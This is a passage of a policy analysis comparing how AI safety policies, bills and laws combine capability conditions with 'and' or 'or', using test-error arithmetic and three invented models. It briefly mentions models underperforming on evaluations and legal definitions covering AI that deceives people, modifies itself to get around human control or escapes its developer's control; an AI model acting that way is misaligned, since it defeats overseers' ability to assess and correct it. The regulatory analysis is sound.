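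Resits have the same effect in exams. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams and could retake each one twice. This is an all-of list in which each element is an any-of list of three attempts. With one attempt at each exam, the rule stopped an estimated 83% of the students who fell short of the minimum in at least one subject. With resits, and assuming no further study, it stopped only 47%. But resits also reduced the share of qualified students who failed, from 3.5% to 0.2%. Extra attempts at each element of an all-of trigger would likewise reduce misses and increase false alarms.

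### Errors with a shared cause

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the tests err independently. That is doubtful when one team runs them all on the same version of a model with the same prompts and tools, because weak prompts or missing tools can make every test understate the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (best-of-N). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. A model may also underperform on tests even when the prompts and tools are good.

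When tests share errors, an all-of trigger becomes somewhat better at detecting a model with every ability, but an any-of trigger loses most of its protection against misses. Suppose that 5% of evaluations have a setup so weak that every test misses, while the tests err independently in the rest. Each test still detects 90% of real abilities overall. For a model with all three abilities, the all-of trigger fires 81% of the time, compared with 73% if all errors were independent. The any-of trigger misses the model 5% of the time, up from 0.1%, and adding more tests with the same setup can't bring that rate below 5%.

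A regulator who doesn't know how the errors are related can only put limits on how often a trigger fires. Böttcher and colleagues give the formulas for these limits, the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. For three tests with 90% detection rates, an all-of trigger fires between 70% and 90% of the time when all three abilities are present. For ten tests the range is 0% to 90%, so the 35% in the worked example could be much too high or much too low.

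Böttcher and colleagues also checked whether the results of nine COVID-19 antibody tests depended on one another. Among infected people, a positive result on one test made a positive result on another about 40% more likely on average. Among uninfected people, negative results were almost independent. AI tests that share prompts and tools seem at least as likely as these antibody tests to miss the same ability together, which is a reason to have separate teams test for it by different methods.

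### The burden of proof

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has an ability. The table compares two rules for a three-element trigger, acting once someone has shown an ability and acting unless someone has ruled it out.

| Findings on the three abilities | All-of, act once shown | All-of, act unless ruled out | Any-of, act once shown | Any-of, act unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three unclear | No duty | Duty | No duty | Duty |
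| Two shown, one unclear | No duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Two shown, one ruled out | No duty | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| Two ruled out, one unclear | No duty | No duty | No duty | Duty |

When all the findings are unclear, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, not on whether the rule is "all of" or "any of". A test that doesn't find a capability doesn't necessarily rule it out. The FDA makes the same point about drug trials, which may fail to find an effect just because they were too small.

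Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was far enough below that threshold. The company expected there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out that the model had reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automating entry-level AI research was becoming more difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

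Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds, which is closer to "act once shown". One condition is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, but need only find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. A single condition can therefore contain two standards of proof, and changing either standard could change when the duty begins, even if every "and" and "or" stays the same.

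Under an all-of rule, evaluators can stop testing once they rule out one ability. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* describes the same procedure in medicine, where doctors stop at the first negative result under an all-of rule and at the first positive result under an any-of rule. Stopping early saves doctors unnecessary tests, but the developer of Model B could rule out self-modification first and stop, and no one would measure the model's score of 125 on cyberattacks. The negative result might also be wrong. If a model has all ten abilities on a list and each test misses 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one test will miss an ability and wrongly clear the model.

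Ruling out every element of an any-of trigger takes more work but tells the developer more about the model. One test can sometimes rule out two elements. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. The inference is sound if no model could automate research without being able to do those tasks. But if the test missed a model's ability to do them, the developer could wrongly rule out both thresholds. Once a model passes the easier test, the developer has to test for the thresholds themselves.

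## How do bills and contracts define superintelligence and general AI?

Two bills in the US Congress define artificial superintelligence, though neither has passed. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025, S. 2938, a system must have every characteristic on a list to qualify. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493, joins its conditions with "or", so a system qualifies by meeting any one of them.

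### An all-of list with soft edges

Under S. 2938, an AI is a superintelligence if it has all three of the following characteristics or "can easily be modified" to have them. In shortened form, the U.S. Senate text lists:

1. working autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals
2. matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptation
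3. potentially being able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The first characteristic implicitly combines about five conditions, all of which must be met, and the bill doesn't quantify any of them. The second requires only "most" domains or tasks, but the word "including" may make three of them compulsory. If so, a model that matched people at nine-tenths of cognitive work but couldn't learn anything new on the job might not meet the second characteristic. GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain in 2025, storing new information.

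The third characteristic is worded much more loosely. A regulator might need only a good argument to show that a model "potentially" could rewrite itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control, whereas showing that it does rewrite itself would require a demonstration. But the item ends with the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which may describe any AI that can modify itself or may be a further condition that someone has to prove.

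On a strict reading, the definition covers none of the three invented models. Model A falls short on all three elements, with scores of 40, 35 and 20, and Model C falls short on each by 20 points. Model B meets the autonomy (130) and breadth (140) elements but not the self-modification element (30).

The soft wording could cover Model B. If "potentially" lowers the required level of self-modification to 30% of what a strict reading demands, Model B just meets it. Giving the model access to its own training code might also count as an easy modification. Model C would need to improve by 25% at everything, which better tools or a cheap round of further training could conceivably achieve. The bill sets no limit on cost, time or skill, so it is unclear whether this would count as "easily". Model A would need to become two and a half to five times better on the three elements, which is clearly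 not easy.

"Potentially" softens only the third characteristic, so the definition would still exclude a model that could modify itself but lost track of its work after an hour.

### What S. 2938 uses the definition for

The definition of superintelligence guides the government's research. No developer's duty depends on it, because the testing requirement is based on a training-compute figure, which the Secretary of Energy could replace only with Congress's approval. The testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would draw up options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely. If the definition is too narrow, the programme would report on the wrong subject, but models would still be tested. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so a characteristic that first appeared in the eighth year might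 come too late for the programme to study.

The same bill uses an any-of definition for incidents. An "adverse AI incident" is any one of six things, one of which, a loss-of-control scenario, is itself any one of seven. The first of those seven is behaving contrary to instructions or programming, which arguably includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. That breadth does little harm in a programme that collects data on how likely incidents are, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule that punished developers for each incident.

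The bigger gap in the bill concerns timing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a broadly favourable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill's text is a little less clear. It counts a person who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and developers must hand over materials on request. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests training has already happened. The ban on deploying without taking part also applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use Model B for its own research for some time before the ban applied.

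### Two routes joined by "or"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted. The definition changed over the next three weeks. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The accompanying press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

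Sanders and Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill counts a system as a superintelligence if it outperforms people cognitively across most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

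It also contains two wider triggers. One would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal figure. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The other is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the purest any-of rule in either bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, says the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Internal deployment counts too, which closes the gap MIRI found in S. 2938. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and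 development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Self-modification is the third characteristic in the Hawley-Blumenthal list, and under that bill (S. 2938) an AI that has it is a superintelligence only if it also has autonomy and breadth. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a similar ability is enough on its own to make a system illegal.

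The table applies both definitions to the invented models, under the strict reading of S. 2938. This assumes that a score of 100 for breadth means human-level performance across most domains, and that a score of 100 for cyber attack is enough for the hacking trait.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal superintelligence | Sanders-Casar: beats people in most domains | Sanders-Casar: could disempower humanity | Sanders-Casar: has a precursor trait |
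|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (specialist) | No, has none of three | No | Probably not | Yes, hacking |
| Model B (one gap) | No, has two of three | Yes | Unclear | Yes, hacking |
| Model C (even, middling) | No, has none of three | No | Probably not | Not from these scores |

Model B is a superintelligence under one bill but not the other, and its weak self-modification is the only reason for the difference. Model A isn't a superintelligence under either bill, but the precursor ban would still make possessing it a crime.

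It is doubtful that Model C falls outside the ban, because none of the four columns measures deception. If the deception trait requires only that a system can mislead people, most chatbots probably have it, and the ban covers all three models. An any-of rule is at least as broad as the element that is easiest to meet, so one loosely worded trait can make the ban broad even if the other five are carefully defined.

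### Does the bill ban human-level AI, or today's AI?

As Roll Call explains, people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AGI for AI that equals human reasoning. The sponsors' first summary blurred the two by including systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which are closer to AGI. This could matter in practice. On the day they published the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. S. 2938 also contains the words "match or exceed", but it requires two other characteristics as well, which limit the effect of those words in a way that an any-of definition would not.

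The introduced text partly answers this objection. Like Stan, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human ability, not one that equals it. How much that helps depends on how uneven the system's abilities are. A model with perfectly even abilities would go from matching people to beating them after a tiny improvement. A jagged model could beat people in six of ten domains and trail them in the other four. The bill would then treat it as a superintelligence, although it would not even be AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks in all ten.

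Sanders has described superintelligence more narrowly than his bill does. In a post that Axios quotes, he called it a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This is an all-of description with two elements, closer to Hawley and Blumenthal's definition than to the one in his bill.

Reason mainly objects to the precursor ban, which it argues would outlaw AI that companies already use. The evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. These are two of the six traits, and the ban covers AI with any one of them.

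Anthropic's 2025 threshold required a model to "fully automate" entry-level research work. The bill's research trait requires a model only to "automate or greatly accelerate" the process, so either is enough, and the bill doesn't specify full automation. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating the process. That wouldn't matter for a model that qualified by automating the process, although a court might still ask how much of it the model must automate.

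According to Roll Call, Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill wouldn't pause a narrow medical model below the compute threshold, but that doesn't answer the complaint about frontier models. A more direct reply would be that the sponsors mean to stop those models. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff and said, "You hit the brakes." On that view, an any-of rule that is triggered immediately is working as intended. The disagreement is then about whether current models are dangerous enough to stop, and choosing between "and" and "or" in the definition can't settle it.

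The label still matters, because a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not expect it to cover a model that is merely good at hacking. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill would avoid the dispute over combining traits, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it.

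### Can a law ban an outcome before it happens?

The other way to meet the Sanders-Casar definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, resembles proposals that a lawyer criticised a year earlier in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Some campaigners define the AGI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a ban defined by its outcome can't take effect until that outcome has occurred, when nobody is left to enforce it. Other laws can be enforced before harm occurs. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security even without a breach, and US export controls punish the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of intent.

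The essay recommends banning precursors defined by exact thresholds. Its model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Its illustrative precursors for AI include autonomous replication, gathering resources at scale, and systematic deception.

The nuclear comparison is useful but inexact. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans inspections using the plutonium and uranium figures, which mark the amounts at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is a rule-out standard, like those some AI companies have adopted, rather than a legal limit. The missile threshold is an all-of rule that combines payload and range. It works well because an inspector can measure both on the same missile, and because a rocket that carries a heavy load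 only five kilometres isn't much use for delivering a nuclear weapon to another country.

The original objection fails against the Sanders-Casar bill. In the words of the sponsors' summary, the bill requires a system to have "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" disempowerment, and a system can have an ability before it uses it. The weaker objection that nobody can test for this ability directly still holds. Evaluators would have to infer it from other abilities, such as long-range planning, hacking, persuasion and acquiring money or computers. The phrase therefore implicitly requires several abilities at once, and a developer could answer each worrying result by pointing to some other step that the model hadn't been shown to manage. If the government has to prove the whole ability, a system will probably be found to meet this part of the definition only very late.

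Another reply, which the essay attributes to the writer TsviBT, is that legal systems routinely use fuzzy definitions, such as the boundary between murder and manslaughter. The essay's response is that society can absorb a mistake about one killing but not one about extinction, and that companies are skilled at staying just inside vague rules, as they do with tax. According to the essay, an AGI ban would probably follow the EU AI Act and rely on fines, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business.

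The Sanders-Casar bill addresses that last worry with prison terms of up to twenty years. It also bans precursors, as the essay recommends, but its phrase "greatly accelerate" is far less precise than a limit of 8 kilograms. The only exact threshold in the reported text is for compute, which the essay predicted policymakers would fall back on if nobody gave them a better measure.

Critics disagree about how strict the penalties should be. The essay calls for strict liability, which would make a developer liable even if it took every care. Reason objects that criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that tested carefully and wrongly ruled out a trait would probably not be reckless, but it would be liable under a strict rule. Strict liability gives companies a strong reason to stay well below the threshold. But if it carried prison terms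 and applied to a system with any of six loosely defined traits, it would also punish people for errors they had little chance of avoiding.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is implicitly an all-of definition. A system must work with little supervision, outperform people rather than just match them, and do so across more than half of the work in an economy that includes accountancy, nursing, plumbing and sales. Most jobs also combine many tasks, so a system that writes better legal briefs than any lawyer but can't interview a client has outperformed lawyers at only part of their work.

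"Most" has no unit here either. It could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages, and whether an AI qualifies also depends on whether physical work counts. Suppose work done on computers accounts for 60% of all wages. An AI that outperforms people at 80% of that work and at no physical work has reached 48% of the total, so it is not AGI. At 85%, it reaches 51% of the total and is AGI. If only computer work counts, the AI qualifies once it outperforms people at more than half of that work.

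Model B might well meet this definition, since it has both autonomy and breadth and the charter doesn't require self-modification. The same model could then count as AGI under OpenAI's definition, as a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's, and as neither under Hawley and Blumenthal's. Models A and C don't meet the charter's definition.

Large sums of money once depended on this vague phrase. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. This trigger was unusual because it removed rights from a partner instead of imposing a safety duty on a developer. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since it would gain from the declaration at Microsoft's expense.

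In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had set a financial test for AGI, which systems would meet if they could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Profit is far easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A specialist like Model A could pass if enough customers paid for its one skill, and a fully general system might never pass if OpenAI gave it away.

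OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board could no longer trigger the AGI provisions alone. Less also depended on a declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. This last term is an any-of rule, and because one of its conditions is a date, those rights would end even if the panel never verified AGI.

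A further amendment in April 2026 replaced the ability test with fixed dates in the main commercial terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but is no longer exclusive. The expert panel seems to have little or nothing left to decide. When Brockman said five months after the amendment that Astra could qualify as AGI, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue no longer depended on whether it did.

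## How do frontier AI laws combine their conditions?

The superintelligence bills in Congress are still proposals. The frontier AI laws that the European Union, South Korea and several US states have enacted base their duties on how much computation a developer used, how general or advanced the model is and, in California, the developer's revenue. They seldom make a duty depend on a list of dangerous abilities. The laws join most of their conditions with "and", so they tend not to cover a narrow model with one dangerous skill, though the reason differs by law.

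### Two steps in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a developer first checks whether its model is a *general-purpose AI model*, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. If it is, the developer then checks whether the model has *systemic risk*, which adds safety duties such as evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and keeping the model secure.

The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page comes to this:

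general-purpose = significant generality AND competence at a wide range of distinct tasks AND can be integrated into a variety of other systems

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Almost any useful model meets the third condition, and the first two overlap so much that it's hard to picture a model that meets one but not the other. In practice, the definition has a single requirement, breadth, which it doesn't quantify.

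The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a precise list of required abilities as "not feasible", because these models and their uses vary so much. They offer a rough test instead:

training compute above 10²³ AND (generates language OR makes images from text OR makes video from text)

The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on a large amount of data. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

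The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this test as "not an absolute rule". A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations passes the test but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one narrow job. A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it is broad enough. The test therefore creates only a starting assumption, and hard cases still depend on the vague definition.

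Model A, the hacking specialist, would presumably write code, which the Commission counts as text, so with enough compute it would initially be classed as general-purpose. Its developer could then argue from its breadth score of 35 that it is too narrow for that category, and the argument would work however good the model was at hacking.

The Commission's own examples don't quite fit its test. The only image generation the test mentions is from text, but the Commission treats a model that makes higher-resolution versions of existing images as passing.

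### How many domains make a model general?

Unlike the Commission's guidelines, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tests cognitive domains. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it as outside advice. The study starts from fourteen cognitive abilities and picks four as the core: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

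In their method, a language model first labels each test question with the level of each ability it demands. To measure reasoning at level 4, evaluators keep only the questions that demand level-4 reasoning and no more than level 4 of any other ability. This makes it less likely that a failure is due to some other weakness. The tested model's reasoning score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues propose tying the levels to the share of people who could answer a question, about one in ten at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3.

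That leaves four scores to combine. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the required level is 3.5.

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains must pass | three pass | No |
| Three of four must pass | three pass | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | No |

With the arithmetic mean, strong domains can make up for a weak one. A low score pulls the other two averages down more, the harmonic mean most of all, so they behave somewhat like an all-of rule.

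Burden and colleagues leave the rule open. They mention requiring three of the four domains as one possible approach, and elsewhere give two or more as an example. They are wary of requiring all four because even the best models have occasional blind spots, so it could exclude models that most people would call general-purpose.

When the study tried the averages on fifteen models, the kind of average hardly mattered, because those models had fairly even scores across these domains. The required level mattered a lot, as the study reports that eight models qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever average is used. It suggests that 4.0 is about right because that level includes models such as GPT-4o, which people intuitively regard as general-purpose. But its own averages for GPT-4o run from 3.84 to 3.90, so a threshold of 4.0 would exclude it.

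The choice of domains may matter more than the rule for combining them. Memory is one of the ten abilities that Burden and colleagues left out of their core. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it would fail an all-of rule that included memory, but that score might not count against it at all under a rule that used their core.

### The EU's routes to systemic risk

Once a model is general-purpose, the "or" begins. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes and requires only one of them:

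systemic risk = general-purpose AND (high-impact capabilities OR designation by the Commission)

*High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

The standard is relative, and the Commission expects the level to move as models improve. Model C, which scores 80 on everything, would have high-impact capabilities in a year when no other model scored higher, but might no longer have them two years later, even if it hadn't changed.

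It is also unclear whether a model must match the leading models at every skill or only one. If one company's model leads in mathematics and another's in hacking, an all-of reading could exclude both, since each trails the other somewhere. An any-of reading would include a model that matched the leaders at a single skill. The Commission avoids the problem by reading the phrase as "amongst the most advanced models" overall, and considers compute and benchmark scores together. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a similar approach, using principal components analysis, which compresses many correlated scores into a few numbers, to place models on a general scale of capability. Exceptional performance at one skill would probably do little to raise a model's position on that scale.

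The 10²⁵ figure mainly shifts the burden of proof. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training is complete. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced or doesn't pose systemic risks for some other reason, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission counts safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. That seems right, since otherwise a company could use its safeguards to escape the rules that require them.

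In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As more ordinary models pass it, more developers will have good grounds for contesting the presumption. The question now matters in practice because the EU's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

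The designation route lets the Commission add a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the leading models. The Commission must consider a list of criteria. The list in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The Act doesn't make any single criterion necessary or sufficient.

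The word "impact" makes this route cover more than a model's abilities. According to the preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model should count as posing systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the EU market because of its reach. A mediocre model with hundreds of millions of users might therefore qualify.

### A protein model outside the gate

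None of these routes covers a model that fails the first step. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective and acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Still, the Act is meant to cover this kind of danger. Its preamble mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and its designation criteria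 give biological sequences as an example of a model's input or output.

But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model. ESM3 doesn't produce human language, so it fails the Commission's rough test for one. It also resembles one of the guidelines' out-of-scope examples, one trained specifically to model "weather patterns or physical systems". The first element of the formula is false, so the conditions in brackets can't change the result.

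ESM3 falls short on compute too. Hopkins, in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, puts its training compute at about 10²⁴ operations, the most of any biological model at the time but a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The version with the fewest access controls, which anyone can download, has 1.4 billion. If it was trained on a similar amount of data, it used about a seventieth of the compute, which would make it the furthest from regulation, below even the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

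The main question is whether a model can be general within one field. ESM3 can invent protein sequences, predict their structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure and label what a protein does. A biologist might well call those distinct tasks. One passage of the preamble supports that reading, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as having significant generality. The next passage suggests otherwise, since its examples are text, audio, images and video. Qureshi and colleagues have the better argument about the Act's purpose, but the Commission's reading is closer to what most people mean by "general-purpose".

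### South Korea's three criteria

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that its safety duties for frontier models apply only if a model meets all three criteria:

frontier duties = at least 10²⁶ operations AND state-of-the-art technology AND potential for widespread, significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights

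The third element should be the easiest to meet, because it needs only a potential impact on any one of three things. The compute element is the most precise, with a threshold ten times the EU's. Developers are most likely to dispute "state of the art". It is relative, like the EU's "most advanced", but here a model must meet it. A model can lose that status when a rival releases a better one, even though it is still just as dangerous. A model with uneven capabilities might also be state of the art at hacking and well behind at everything else.

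A developer that meets all three criteria must manage risks throughout the model's life, using assessors who are independent of its development and marketing teams. It must report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, and document its safety measures within three months of determining that the model qualifies. A developer that decides its model is no longer state of the art may never face that three-month deadline. Eichen's guide doesn't name any model that meets the criteria. Fines go up to only 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any.

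The Korean list doesn't require a model to be general. If a company used 10²⁶ operations to train a model that only designed proteins, and it was the best of its kind, the Korean duties could apply to it even though the EU's would not. An all-of rule therefore isn't always narrower than one with an "or" in it, because that depends on which elements the drafters include.

The Act also has a separate track for *high-impact* AI, which covers uses such as energy supply, healthcare, hiring and loans. This track can apply to systems that the frontier rules don't cover. Eichen points out that the statute appears to cover all AI in the listed fields, while the ministry's guidelines add a second step, in which the operator assesses whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or rights. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they in effect require a system to meet both conditions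 to count as high-impact. A system generally doesn't meet the second condition if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and its definitions build on one another.

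frontier model = trained on broad data AND designed for general output AND adaptable to a wide range of tasks AND more than 10²⁶ operations

large frontier developer = develops a frontier model AND had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates

All frontier developers have some duties, including reporting serious incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework. Neither definition requires a model to have a dangerous ability. A company with $400 million in revenue would not need a framework, even if it trained the same model as a company that did.

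The dangerous abilities come in through the definition of a *catastrophic risk*, which the framework has to address:

catastrophic risk = (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured OR more than $1 billion in property damage) AND a single incident AND (expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon OR an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime OR escape from the control of the developer or user)

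The last bracket is an any-of list, so a developer must still consider biological weapons even if its model is bad at hacking. But the middle item adds a second condition, covering a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal uses Model A to attack a hospital network and guides it through each stage because the model can't plan the operation itself. Even if more than 50 people died, the incident would arguably fit none of the three items. The definition would then leave out Model A's greatest strength, hacking, because the model is weak at long autonomous work.

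SB 53 also leaves each large developer to set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the company rather than the legislature chooses between "all of" and "any of". The framework's wording has legal force because the company must comply with its own framework, and critics have already alleged one breach.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar structure but a different victim threshold, at least 100 people. Its list of harms had two branches, weapons of mass destruction and conduct by an AI model. The second branch applied only if the conduct took place without meaningful human intervention and would have been a crime of a specified kind if a person had done it. The word "both" in the text made clear that the two conditions had to be met together, but the wording left the same gap for an attack guided by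 a person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's.

### The biology branch of order 14110

President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 dealt with the problem that ESM3 poses for the EU. It used an all-of definition of a "dual-use foundation model" with five conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), have at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to perform that well also counted. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill later used the same idea for superintelligence.

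The last element gave three examples joined by "or": helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model needed only one such capability, but it also had to meet the other four elements. On a strict reading, ESM3 would have failed here too for lack of breadth.

The order's reporting duty didn't wait for anyone to settle that. Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, companies had to report on any model that met a much simpler formula:

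report = more than 10²⁶ operations OR (trained mainly on biological sequence data AND more than 10²³ operations)

Peppin and colleagues (2025) mention the order's biological threshold among the early attempts to write biological risk into AI rules. It was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, and ESM3, trained with about 10²⁴ operations, exceeded the biological one. This second branch required no judgement about a model's generality, but drafters had to anticipate each dangerous specialism. The order had no similar branch for models specialised in cyberattacks, and it is no longer in force.

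The table compares the four formulas on the assumption that training took 10²⁴ operations for Model A, 3 × 10²⁶ for Model B and 5 × 10²⁵ for Model C.

| | EU systemic risk | South Korea | California frontier model | Order 14110 reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (specialist) | Probably not, too narrow | No, too little compute | No, too little compute | No |
| Model B (one gap) | Presumed | Yes, if state of the art | Yes | Yes |
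| Model C (even, middling) | Presumed | No, too little compute | No, too little compute | No |
| ESM3 | No, not general-purpose | No, too little compute | No, too little compute | Yes, biology branch |

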